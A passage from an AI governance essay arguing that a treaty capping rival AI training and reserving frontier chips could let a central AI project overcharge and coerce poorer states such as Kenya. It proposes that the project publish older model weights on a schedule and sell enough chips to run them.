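Now suppose that China accepts the project's terms and Chinese companies stop improving their open models. After a few years, the project's model is worth $200 to the clinic and the free one is still worth $80. The project can now charge up to $120, six times as much as before, although the treaty has not changed. Losing access would also cost the clinic six times as much, so the project can coerce much more effectively by threatening to cut it off.

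The limits in actual proposals would have less extreme effects. Under Forethought's cap, Chinese developers could keep publishing better models. MIRI's much lower cap would severely hold back free models, but no project would be pulling ahead of them.

Kenya also needs chips to run a free model. Because Forethought's draft reserves frontier chips for members, Kenya might have the weights of an excellent Chinese model but no good way to run it for millions of people. It would have to use older chips or chips bought before the treaty. The chip rule could therefore do more than the training cap to make Kenya dependent on the project.

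Free models are under pressure even without a treaty. OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned US policymakers about powerful open-weight models, though Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that both companies stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of these models. But the danger is real. In June, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, and warned that some could release them without safeguards. Chinese companies could also stop publishing new models, and the November chip rule may slow those companies down.

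A state that agrees to a ban on rival training should therefore ask for something to replace the free models it would lose. The project could publish the weights of its own older models on a fixed schedule, perhaps two years after it first used them, except for any that were still dangerous. The project would also have to let Kenya buy enough chips to run them.
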